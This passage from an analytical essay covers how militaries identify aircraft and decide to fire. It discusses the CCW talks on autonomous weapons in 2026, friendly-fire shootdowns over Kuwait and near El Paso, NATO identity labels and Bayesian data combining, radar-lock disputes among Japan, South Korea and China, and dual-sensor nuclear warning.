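Protocol I, which applies during armed conflict, defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". A crew that fires to protect its ship in wartime is therefore making an attack and must take the precautions required by Article 57. Self-defence may override a weapons control status, but it doesn't suspend that duty. It mostly affects how much checking is feasible.

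The doubt rule protects civilians, so it did not cover the pilots in several of the accidents since 1987. Those whom the Patriot batteries and the Gettysburg fired on were combatants. International humanitarian law has few rules on forces that shoot down their own or an ally's aircraft, so rules of engagement and military discipline are the main protection for these pilots.

During a war, a crew that correctly identifies an enemy bomber may normally attack it because of what it is. In peacetime, a foreign bomber near a warship is usually doing nothing unlawful, and the crew may fire only if an attack is under way or, as many governments accept, imminent. The response must also be necessary and proportionate. Because the aircraft's behaviour matters more than its identity in peacetime, rules of engagement then emphasise hostile intent, and a crew with software that recognised aircraft perfectly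 would still have to judge whether to shoot.

Civil aircraft have extra protection. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, governments amended the Chicago Convention on civil aviation to say that states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The amendment, which does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, took effect in 1998, ten years after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner.

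A state that claims self-defence may later have to prove its facts. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2003 on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. One of them, in April 1988, followed a mine explosion that damaged the frigate Samuel B. Roberts. Mines found in the same area had serial numbers matching those of mines aboard an Iranian ship that the Americans had caught laying mines. The court called this evidence highly suggestive but not conclusive, and held that the United States had not justified its attack. This is much stricter than asking what a reasonable captain believed, partly because the court was judging a considered decision that a state made days after the explosion, rather than one a crew made within minutes.

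It isn't always clear which body of law applies. The United States was neutral in the Iran-Iraq war, yet the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian boats when it shot down the airliner. A lawyer could treat that as a brief armed conflict, with a duty to verify the target and a presumption in favour of civilians, or as an act of self-defence that depended on whether an attack seemed imminent. Software would need to be told which rules were in force, and a captain may have to decide that before any lawyer has.

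### What governments agreed in September 2026

The experts who discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains "elements" for a future instrument but leaves open whether that instrument should be binding. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft circulated the day before the adoption.

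The report defines a weapon by what it can do. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition and that the designer's purpose is irrelevant. On that reading, a Patriot battery would meet the definition even while its crew was firing manually, because it has an automatic mode. The definition leaves out weapons that attack a specific group of targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation of vehicles. If a civilian lorry has joined that formation, the new elements do not cover the resulting doubt, but Protocol I still applies.

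In den Bosch summarised the rest a week later for diplomats preparing the review conference, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The elements confirm that international humanitarian law applies. They require control and human judgement to ensure compliance, and specify how people exercise both. They also include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects in different circumstances.

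The July draft gave more detail. Commenting on it, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) highlights paragraph 32, which prohibited using a weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Paragraph 36 listed practical measures for human judgement and control. Other paragraphs called for realistic testing and for weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

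Some of this seems to have been dropped from the adopted elements. Austria's delegate complained that a few governments had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, which reposts a German news report, repeats criticism that the adopted elements lack safeguards on traceability, predictability and reliability. In den Bosch's summary mentions none of the three. Paragraph 32 was apparently still worded as a duty on the last day, since Turkey's delegate listed it among the paragraphs containing the word "must".

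Neither In den Bosch's summary nor the Red Cross comments on the draft mention a required level of certainty about a target's identity. A requirement to anticipate effects doesn't set one, because a commander could anticipate that his drone will hit one bus for every 99 armoured vehicles and still have to decide whether the law permits that.

The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for treaty negotiations but wanted it to include a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and a rule restricting all others to targets that are military objectives by nature. The chair's December 2025 draft had contained that restriction, but the July draft dropped it. Without these additions, the ICRC said, the text risked merely restating existing law.

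Before the experts adopted the report, Turkey's delegate said that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In Turkey's view, a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. Turkey is not a party to Protocol I, and it refused to treat the report's paragraphs on duties as settled customary law.

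One government's statement does not determine what the text means for other states, but British, American and Russian policy also does not rule out attacks without human confirmation. The consensus on "control and human judgement" therefore leaves open whether a person must ever look at the target.

### The review conference

The CCW's member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with these elements, and agreed on a mandate for two more years of work. According to Anews, the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or take another legal form.

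Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference agreed to "develop" a pact because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but Khaama Press notes that any of the 128 member states can block a decision. The United States had wanted the work to last five years instead of two, according to HeadTopics.

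Supporters of a treaty can cite large numbers of states, but the counts measure different positions. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text, 66 of them CCW members. About 100 backed binding rules at the conference. In October, 163 had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A state can support an instrument without insisting that it be binding. Germany, for example, said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but did not rule out supporting a different mandate.

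Austria mainly argues that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way, which would weaken the law. It also told the preparatory meeting that another round of discussion would not resolve the points left open in September. The ICRC adds that bans have worked best when governments agreed to them before armies depended on the weapon, as with blinding lasers in 1995. That precedent is weaker here because armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles and radars, but it supports acting early on weapons that target people.

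Russia answers that existing law already covers these weapons fully and sees no convincing case for preventive bans. It also expects the weapons to reduce harm in war. Turkey opposes using the experts' work as a step towards a binding treaty, and does not want any text to require states to share source code or training data. Protocol I and customary law do apply, whatever the conference decides. But an engineer cannot work out from that alone what to program, because the people who rely on that law disagree about when an attack begins, how much doubt bars it and whether military value can lower the standard.

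A new treaty could be useful without settling all of this. The two rules that the Red Cross found missing would bar autonomous weapons from targeting people and objects such as borrowed trucks, whose status can change within minutes. They would give less protection to an airliner near a warship, because a bomber is a military objective by nature and a weapon could lawfully search for one. The airliner's passengers would still depend on the weapon distinguishing their plane from a bomber.

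## Why do allies and agencies disagree about the same contact?

Two forces on the same side can disagree about whether an aircraft is a threat, even if both mean to follow the law. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighter-bombers over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

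CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, gave its account the same day in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It said the jets "were mistakenly shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses" at 11:03 p.m. Eastern Time on 1 March (7:03 a.m. in Kuwait). Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time.

"Air defenses" could mean a missile battery or a fighter. Many people first suspected a Patriot battery. By 3 March, people familiar with the episode were pointing to at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal's sources said a single Kuwaiti pilot fired three missiles. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, calls the single-pilot account uncorroborated.

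Some physical evidence supports it. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested that the missiles were small, heat-seeking and fired from behind. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes a video in which an F/A-18 and a stricken F-15E appear close together. Nobody has confirmed that the video is authentic, although TWZ thinks it is.

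Official findings have added little. In August, *Iranian F-5s Bombing U.S. Forces In Kuwait Should Be A Wake-Up Call* (Trevithick, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the mistake happened. In late September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the causes were still unclear. *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause.

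New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (2026) presented the shootdown as a warning about AI and favoured the Patriot explanation. If the later reports are right, a person in a cockpit decided to fire, and there is no public evidence that software chose the targets.

It is less clear who decided that the jets were hostile. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a third-hand Romanian version of the Journal's story, reports that the Kuwaitis declared them hostile when they appeared on radar. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the jets, and that the Kuwaiti pilot then "[saw] what he wanted to see", though the former pilot found even this hard to believe. If so, the Kuwaiti pilot's look at the jets was a weak check on the controller's judgement.

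### Which information was missing?

A Kuwaiti pilot could have recognised the F-15Es in several ways. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes the information that allies normally share, most of which remains unaccounted for.

| Information | What it could have shown | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A valid friendly code | Both types of jet carry IFF, but it is unclear whether the F-15Es' sets were on |
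| Link 16 data link | The F-15Es' positions, as friendly tracks | The Aviationist thinks it unlikely that all the aircraft were connected |
| Air tasking order, the daily list of flights | Who was due to fly, and why | Unclear whether the Kuwaitis had a current copy |
| Airspace control plan | The agreed routes in and out | Unclear whether either side departed from it |
| A close look | An F-15E's shape and markings | The unverified video suggests that the pilot was near enough |

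The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that Western IFF codes change on a schedule. A jet with working equipment can therefore still fail to identify itself if one side has loaded the wrong codes.

Sources disagree even about which way the F-15Es were flying. The Aviationist assumes that they were returning to base, while Iranian pilots quoted by Binnie said the jets were heading for Iran. The tasking order would have shown which account was true.

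The missing reply and the missing data-link track would explain a long-range shot, but they explain a close-range one less well. The former pilot who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine said that a crew without a friendly reply should then identify the aircraft by eye, and that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian jet. TWZ suggests that the Kuwaiti pilot may have mistaken the F-15Es for MiG-29s, which also have two engines and two tail fins, but considers it highly improbable that he would make the same mistake three times.

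That argument is weaker if the jets were flying together. A pilot who had decided that the first was Iranian would naturally assume the same of the others. All three shots could then follow from one mistake, although he would still have had three chances to notice it.

In 1994, over northern Iraq, two US Air Force F-15 pilots visually misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters at close range as Soviet-built Hinds and shot them down, killing 26 people. Nobody had told the helicopter crews to use a different IFF code inside the no-fly zone, so one of the codes they were sending was wrong there. The Air Force and Army had worked in the same airspace for years.

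### What the Kuwaitis had reason to expect

About 21 hours before the shootdown, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to an Army review obtained by the Associated Press, radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded before it hit (*Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*, The Straits Times, 2026). The soldiers had left their bunkers about 20 minutes earlier, after an all-clear.

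Crewed Iranian aircraft may have got through as well. Anonymous US officials told NBC News in April that an Iranian F-5 had bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait, around 1 March. Iran later broadcast interviews with men it presented as the pilots, who claimed their raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting at the F-15Es, though they have an obvious interest in taking credit. Trevithick reports that Glen VanHerck, a retired American general, has also spoken of the raid as fact. Central Command declined to comment. Qatari F-15s shot down two Iranian Su-24 bombers on 2 March.

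So a Kuwaiti controller had more reason to expect Iranian jets than he would have had a week earlier, and after Port Shuaiba he knew how much harm a missed threat could do. But an unidentified jet over Kuwait was still more likely to be American than Iranian, because Central Command had 200 fighters in the campaign and the reported Iranian raid involved two or three. An American planner with the day's flight list would have expected almost every fast jet in that airspace to be friendly.

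The two countries may also have applied different rules. The former pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a missing transponder signal does not justify an attack, because the aircraft must also show hostile intent. That accurately describes how American crews treat an unidentified aircraft, but Kuwait has not published its orders. If Kuwait had declared Iran's air force hostile, its pilot would have needed only to believe that the jets were Iranian before firing.

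### A balloon or a drone over El Paso

Agencies within a single government can disagree just as sharply. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection officers fired an anti-drone laser borrowed from the military at an object near El Paso, Texas. On the night of 10 February, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls civilian airspace, announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over the city, then lifted it the next morning.

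Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the authorities had dealt with a cartel drone. Unnamed officials told reporters that the laser had hit a party balloon, and that the FAA had closed the airspace because the Pentagon wanted to keep using the laser before the two agencies had agreed on whether it was safe near airliners.

Officials had some reason to expect a drone. General Gregory Guillot, who commands US forces in North America, told senators in 2024 that drones probably crossed the Mexican border more than 1,000 times a month. But to judge what a small, slow object is likely to be, an officer also needs to know how many balloons drift over a city of nearly 700,000 people. Comparing the object's movement with the wind would have helped too, since a balloon can't fly against it.

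The agencies also faced different risks. A border officer who destroys a balloon by mistake loses almost nothing, so even a modest chance that it is a drone seems to justify firing. The FAA has to consider what lies behind the target, because a laser beam that misses keeps going and could dazzle an airline pilot some distance away. That danger is the same whether the object is a balloon or a drone, so even if they had identified the object perfectly, the agencies would still have disagreed about the laser.

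On 26 February the military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles south-east of El Paso. Members of Congress said it belonged to Customs and Border Protection. The FAA closed more airspace. The military lacked information that the border agency had about where its drone was. A shared flight schedule or a telephone call might have saved the drone.

People decided to fire in both incidents, and no public evidence suggests that either laser selected its target automatically. An automated system would still have lacked the border agency's flight plan.

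The Pentagon and the FAA then agreed to test the laser together in New Mexico. Such tests can show how far away the beam remains dangerous and what it does to an aircraft's skin or a pilot's eyes. They don't establish how sure an officer must be that an object is a drone, or which agency makes the final decision when the two disagree.

### What sharing data can settle

One way to find the cause of such a dispute is to imagine both sides having the same information. The Kuwaitis would probably have held fire if they'd had the American flight list and a working data link. The soldiers at Fort Hancock would almost certainly have spared a drone they knew to be American. Both cases look like failures to share data. At El Paso, the Pentagon and the FAA could have watched the same video of the balloon and still disagreed about using the laser.

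Allies sometimes have good reasons to withhold data. A list of flights would be valuable to an enemy, and so would IFF codes, since an enemy who copied them could pass as a friend. The risk of a leak grows with each force that holds the codes. But a force without them may get no reply from friendly jets and be unable to identify the jets as friendly. A government that wants to keep a mission secret from an ally can at least tell it to hold fire in a corridor for an hour, without saying what will fly there.

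Differences in base rates are harder to fix because they often come from secret intelligence or recent experience. Sharing data also will not make two governments fear the same mistakes.

### NATO's common labels

NATO has tried to make at least the description of a contact uniform. Its members use a standard set of identities for tracks:

| Identity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has evaluated the contact yet |
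| Unknown | Someone has evaluated it but could not identify it |
| Assumed friend | Probably friendly, judging by its behaviour, characteristics or origin |
| Friend | Belongs to a friendly force |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile because of its behaviour, characteristics, origin or nationality |
| Hostile | Judged to be a threat on the same kinds of evidence |

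The labels let a Polish radar station pass a track to a Dutch pilot without a long explanation. They also distinguish a "pending" contact, which may become clear as soon as somebody looks at it, from an "unknown" one, which somebody has already tried and failed to identify at least once.

Allies and agencies don't say how much evidence each label needs. Suppose two allies both put the probability that a contact is hostile at 85%. If one uses "hostile" above 80% and the other above 95%, the first will report the contact as hostile and the second as suspect. The label can determine whether a battery fires, because under the weapons control status "weapons tight" it may engage a hostile contact but must normally not fire on a suspect one. A receiving crew that sees only the label cannot tell which standard the sender used.

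A contact can also be labeled "suspect" on evidence as weak as where it came from, much as the crew of the Vincennes treated every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy in 1988.

### Combining the evidence by formula

The Identification Data Combining Process, which NATO sets out in a standard called STANAG 4162, goes further. It merges reports from several sources by Bayes' rule, the method behind the earlier worked example on base rates and losses, but it compares several possible identities at once. The system multiplies each identity's base rate, or prior, by the likelihood of every report, meaning how often a contact of that kind would produce it. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

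> probability of an identity ∝ prior × likelihood of report 1 × likelihood of report 2 × …

Everyone uses the same formula, but their tables of likelihoods may differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that two allies both expect one hostile aircraft for every 20 friendly ones, and that 99% of hostile aircraft fail to answer IFF. For the first ally, 2% of friendly aircraft also fail to answer. The second has older equipment and often receives its codes late, so 20% of friendly aircraft seem silent to it. When a contact does not answer, the first ally should put the probability that it is hostile at 71%, and the second at 20%.

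Both answers are correct. But the second ally would make an error if it used the first ally's table, because it would then treat its own late codes as evidence of an enemy.

Allies must also keep track of where each report came from. Suppose the prior odds that a contact is hostile are 1 to 4, and a radar return favours "hostile" by 4 to 1. The probability that it is hostile is then 50%. If a neighbouring unit receives that track over a data link and sends it back as its own, the system may count the return twice and raise the probability to 80% without any new evidence. In 2003, two Patriot batteries reported a missile before an American jet was lost, and their reports may have misled their command centre in a similar way.

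Members have to agree on the list of possible identities, the prior for the area, and which reports count as independent before the output can mean the same thing to all of them. They also need likelihood tables that fit each force's equipment and common thresholds for turning a probability into a label. Agreeing on the thresholds is the most political part, because a lower threshold for "hostile" leads to more mistaken attacks but fewer missed threats.

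Governments can use the same formula and thresholds to label contacts but keep separate rules on what their forces may do about a hostile one, because the label is not itself an order to fire.

### Drones over NATO's border

The limits of common labels became a practical problem on the night of 9–10 September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Polish and Dutch jets shot some down. Many of the drones were cheap decoys. One house was damaged, apparently by a missile from a Polish jet. Poland called for talks under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and within days the alliance began Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defence along its eastern side.

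A few days later, Romanian F-16 pilots followed a drone through their country's airspace for about 50 minutes. They had permission to shoot, but held fire because of the danger to people on the ground, and the drone left for Ukraine. The pilots over Poland and Romania faced similar objects and made different choices, but they may both have judged the evidence correctly. Even when a drone is certainly Russian, the harm from shooting it down depends on where the wreckage would land.

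Governments then began to change who could order a shootdown. Romania let a military commander decide whether to shoot down drones but kept the decision on crewed aircraft with the defence minister. Lithuania's parliament gave the army wider powers to shoot down drones. These changes save time where a mistake is least likely to kill a crew, although a contact identified as a drone may be something else.

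NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that commanders decide in real time whether to engage an intruder, based on intelligence about the threat it poses. Much then depends on national reservations, the limits a government places on its own forces even when they serve under a NATO commander. According to press reports in October 2025, some members required pilots to see a threat with their own eyes before firing, while others accepted radar data or a contact's speed and direction. At night, a pilot from the first group might have to fly close enough to see a drone that a pilot from the second could already have destroyed.

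NATO members already shared labels and data links, and Eastern Sentry gave them a common operation. They have harmonised more than the Americans and Kuwaitis seem to have done, but mostly in how they describe a contact and send someone to meet it. NATO keeps its detailed rules of engagement secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the reservations members have since dropped.

The reservations make an allied patrol more cautious than some of its members would be alone. When a Dutch pilot flies over Poland, either government's rules can prevent a shot, so the stricter rules apply. Over Kuwait, the two forces operated side by side and either could fire without asking the other, so the decision fell to whichever was readier to shoot.

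## Why do rival states read the same sensor record differently?

Although Japan and South Korea are both US allies, they argued for more than five years about one radar signal. On 20 December 2018 a Japanese P-1 patrol aircraft flew past the South Korean destroyer Gwanggaeto the Great, which was helping a North Korean fishing boat in distress. Japan said the destroyer had aimed its fire-control radar, which guides missiles and guns, at the aircraft, but South Korea denied it. In December 2025 Japan made a similar accusation against Chinese fighters, and that dispute has been harder to contain.

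### How the two kinds of radar differ

A search radar sweeps a wide area, so its beam touches any one aircraft only briefly. If the beam is two degrees wide and the antenna turns once every three seconds, the aircraft receives it for about a sixtieth of a second per turn. A fire-control radar keeps its beam on the target, because it has to measure position and speed precisely enough to guide a weapon. A receiver on the aircraft therefore picks up separate spikes from a search radar and a strong, continuous signal from a fire-control radar.

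A destroyer usually has separate antennas for searching and fire control, so a continuous signal on the right frequency suggests that the fire-control radar is in use. A fighter has less room, and Naval News' *Japan Protests After Chinese J-15 Figthers Lock Radar on JASDF Jets* (2025) explains that one radar typically does both jobs and can switch rapidly between them. The other pilot may notice the switch, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that no missile is being guided, since many modern fighters can guide a missile while their radar keeps searching.

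Even when a radar lock, meaning a fire-control beam held on one target, is certain, its purpose may be unclear. The crew using the radar know whether they are practising, warning the other side off, or preparing to shoot, but the targeted crew know only that someone has completed a step that comes before firing. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Japan shows video of alleged radar lock-on by South Korean warship* describes a lock as a hostile act, one step short of firing.

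How strongly a lock indicates an attack also depends on how common attacks are. If a lock is 100 times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary encounter, then the chance of an attack after a lock is about 1% when one encounter in 10,000 is an attack, and about 50% when one in 100 is. Two states that disagree about how close they are to war will therefore disagree about how likely the same lock is to mean an attack.

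### The destroyer and the patrol aircraft

In *MOD’s final statement regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel* (2019), Japan's Ministry of Defense says its specialists analysed the signal's frequency, intensity and waveform and traced it to a STIR-180, a fire-control radar that the destroyer carried and a South Korean rescue vessel nearby did not. The ministry says the radar illuminated the aircraft several times, each time continuously for a certain period.

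South Korea replied that the destroyer had not used this radar on the aircraft. The Ministry of National Defense's *Official Statement of the ROK MND regarding the JMSDF Patrol Aircraft Incident* (2019) cites two tests under the same conditions, interviews with the crew, and data saved by the ship's combat system. It adds that the crew had already identified the aircraft as friendly by IFF and camera, so they had no reason to aim a weapon's radar at it.

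| | What it released | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | A 13-minute video from the aircraft, and the radar signal converted to sound and edited for security | Precise frequencies, the direction of the signal, the system log |
| South Korea | A short video of the aircraft, and the conclusions of its tests | The radar's frequencies and its record of use |

Anyone who listens to the Japanese recording can hear that the signal is continuous, but cannot tell which ship sent it or on which day. Japan twice proposed comparing its data with the South Korean radar's specifications and record of use. South Korea refused, saying that disclosure would force it to change the weapon systems on all its ships. It wanted Japan to hand over precise frequency data for experts from both countries to examine. Japan refused too, presumably because it did not want to show how much its receivers can measure.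 Both governments had a real reason for secrecy, so neither refusal is strong evidence of lying.

The aircraft's movements don't show whether the radar locked on to it either. South Korea argues that a crew who believed a fire-control radar had locked on to them would have fled at full speed. According to slides that Japan's Ministry of Defense published with its statement, the crew turned away, saw that the destroyer's gun was not pointing at them, and then turned back to view the scene. A sensible crew might do this even after a real lock, because the gun's position was separate evidence that nobody was about to fire it.

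The Japanese crew called the South Korean destroyer on three radio frequencies and got no answer. South Korea says that it received only one of the calls and that an officer misheard "Korea South" as "Korea Coast" through the noise. Japan replies that a training aircraft about 240 kilometres away heard the call.

Japan and South Korea use the same figures for the P-1's flight but disagree about whether it was threatening. At its closest, the aircraft was about 150 metres up and 500 metres from the destroyer. Japan considers this safe and notes that its aircraft photographed the same ship from about that height and distance three times earlier in 2018, without complaint. South Korea considers it threatening and says its own patrol aircraft normally stay 300 metres up and at least 5,500 metres away. According to the Japanese ministry, Korean officials argued that "if the subject of the threat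 feels threatened, it is then a threat". By that test, the destroyer also threatened the P-1 if the aircraft's crew felt threatened by a radar lock.

### A settlement without findings

Meeting in Singapore on 1 June 2024, the two defence ministers ended the dispute. Their *Joint Press Statement* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, announces a document in which the two navies set procedures for communication between ships and aircraft and between headquarters. Asia Business Daily's *Resolution of Korea-Japan Patrol Aircraft Conflict* adds that the navies will keep a safe distance, call each other on agreed frequencies in an agreed order, and comply with the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which 21 navies adopted in 2014.

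The ministers made no finding about the radar. Asked about this, Japan's minister, Minoru Kihara, said that "our respective claims have not changed", according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara in Singapore* (2024). He thought it more urgent to prevent another incident that might cost lives. A Korean official quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Over 4 Years of Korea-Japan Patrol Plane Conflict* gave the more political reason that the two countries' leaders had agreed to rebuild trust, so the defence ministries had to follow.

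The radio procedures would have helped in 2018 whichever government was right, because a crew that can reach the ship can ask about its radar. But the published terms do not specify how to prove a radar lock or which records each navy must keep, so the two governments could have the same dispute after another contested signal.

### The carrier jets

Japan says that J-15 fighters from the Chinese aircraft carrier Liaoning directed radar at Japanese F-15s south-east of Okinawa on 6 December 2025. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025) lists two periods of intermittent illumination, from about 16:32 to 16:35 and from 18:37 to 19:08.

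China rejected the protest the next day. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on Japan's Accusation of Chinese Naval Carrier-Based Aircraft* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs blamed Japanese jets for close reconnaissance and for disrupting normal activities. A day later, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2025*, it explained the radar by saying that carrier aircraft of all countries commonly switch on search radar in flight training, partly for safety. When a reporter later asked Guo whether China denied the intermittent illumination, he repeated this answer, according to the ministry. He came close to accepting that the radar was on but denied that it was a threat.

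Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, answered in *Remarks by Defense Minister against China's Claims on the Radar Incident* (2025) that fighter radar is used both to search and to direct fire, and that a pilot who detects the beam "cannot clearly discern its intended purpose". This ambiguity explains why the pilots felt endangered, but it means the beam alone could not show them a hostile purpose. Koizumi added that nobody using radar for safety would illuminate another jet intermittently. This argument is less convincing, because a search radar intermittently illuminates any aircraft in its path as it sweeps.

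The timing of the pulses would help distinguish a sweep from repeated lock-ons. A sweep should return at fairly regular intervals, whereas a pilot who repeatedly locked on and let go would probably produce longer, irregular bursts. Koizumi did not say which mode the Chinese pilots had used. Analysts cited by Naval News think he wanted to conceal whether Japanese forces can tell the modes apart by their frequencies.

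The governments also disagreed about what warning China had given. On 9 December a Chinese state-media account released a recording of a Chinese ship telling a Japanese ship about the training. Adnkronos' *China Releases Audio Data over Radar Incident* (2025) reports the account's claims that China gave notice twice, that a Japanese jet came within 50 kilometres, and that Chinese forces detected the jet's radar. Koizumi said he knew of no formal notice to pilots or ships. In *Japan Ministry of Defense Statement on the Radar Incident* (2025), Japan acknowledged that one of its ships had received a short message that flight training was about to start, but said the message did not include the area or scale of the training. Japan also denied that its F-15s had used radar against the Chinese jets.

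Much of the two accounts is compatible. A ship can send a real warning that is too vague to mark out an area, and a distance of 50 kilometres is consistent with Japan's claim that its jets stayed beyond visual range. The accounts directly contradict each other about the F-15s' own radar and the purpose of the J-15s' beams.

Takabatake, a researcher at a Japanese institute, argues in *China's Radar Illumination and Information Releases as a Hybrid Warfare Operation* (2026) that China planned the whole episode, combining military intimidation with disinformation. Takabatake cites China's prompt, well-organised response, but any foreign ministry would respond quickly to a public accusation, so speed is weak evidence of a plan. Takabatake's comparison with January 2013 is better supported. According to Japan, a Chinese warship aimed fire-control radar at a Japanese ship and a helicopter that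 month. China did not actively publish its own material then, but it did in 2025.

Relations have not recovered. In June 2026 Chinese state media showed new encounters with Japanese ships and aircraft, as Wei (2026) reported in *China says it warned off multiple Japanese ‘provocations’ during carrier drills*. Days later the state broadcaster claimed that Japan had simulated attacks on the carrier Liaoning, according to Wang (2026) in *Outrageously audacious! Japan actually simulated an attack on the Liaoning aircraft carrier*. Each government has now accused the other of something close to a rehearsed attack.

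*Reconnaissance setup boosts carrier situational awareness* (Liang, 2026) reports that Japan sent up fighters 442 times between April and September 2026, almost 70% more than a year earlier. Of those flights, 285 responded to Chinese aircraft, which is about three encounters every two days in which a pilot might have to interpret a radar beam. *Japonia reacționează după ce China a trimis bombardiere în apropierea teritoriului său* (Mediafax) reports another encounter in early December, when Japan launched fighters after detecting a Chinese bomber and two intelligence aircraft.

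### Why more data may not help

Complete records could have shown whether a particular antenna had transmitted, which was the main question in the 2018 incident. A neutral laboratory might have compared the signal Japan recorded with the Korean radar's signal and announced only whether they matched. But both governments would have had to trust the laboratory with secrets, and even an announced match would have revealed something about Japan's receivers to South Korea. South Korea also doubted that the published sounds came from the day of the incident, so the laboratory would have needed tamper-proof time stamps.

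The same records would settle less about the 2025 incident. They could show which mode the J-15s' radars were in but not why, because a pilot may use search mode to intimidate, or lock on as an exercise without intending to fire.

Governments also publish selectively. China released radio calls that supported its complaint about the training area, and Japan released times that showed how long the illumination lasted. Neither release included the radar data that would identify the mode. The number of items each side publishes mostly reflects the skill of its press office.

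Rival states also keep to different readings because it is hard to admit a mistake. South Korea had announced a "scientifically accurate conclusion" that no ship used the radar, so to reverse itself it would have had to admit both a dangerous act and a false denial. Japan would have had to withdraw an accusation against a friendly navy, which was already demanding an apology for the flight. Each public statement makes a reversal harder. South Korea complained that Japan held a press conference only three hours after the Korean denial, before officials had examined the evidence together. Either side could have conceded more easily if they had compared the evidence privately in the first week.

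### Two sensors for a nuclear attack

Governments had years to argue about these signals, but a missile fired between Russia and the United States arrives in about half an hour. American warning officers therefore look for agreement between two kinds of sensor before they treat a report of a nuclear attack as real, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, while ground radars detect the missile only once it has risen above their horizon, often ten minutes or more into the flight.

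Satellites and radars rely on different physics, so sunlight that causes a false report from a satellite should not cause one from a radar. Suppose each system falsely reports an attack once a year, for ten minutes at a time. If the errors are independent, the false reports will overlap about once in 26,000 years. Errors with a shared cause could overlap far more often.

Three false alarms show how the practice works under pressure.

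| Alarm | What appeared on the screens | What showed it was false | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet attack, from exercise data that had entered the live system | Satellites and radars had detected no launch | About six minutes to check, which would have left some 24 before a land-based missile arrived |
| United States, 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles, caused by a faulty computer chip | The sensors had detected nothing, and headquarters had conflicting displays | Minutes, during which bomber crews started their engines |
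| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles, from sunlight reflected off clouds | Petrov's judgement, and later the lack of any radar detection | A few minutes for his report, with perhaps 15 left when radar could confirm it |

The times remaining assume a land-based missile. One fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, so the six-minute check of 1979 would have left about four minutes.

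In both American cases, the fault was between the sensors and the screens. The sensors were right, and officers discovered this by checking them directly. If they had relied on the display, a second sensor would have given little protection, because false data can imitate any number of sensors. Two reports are independent only if they reach the decision-maker by separate routes.

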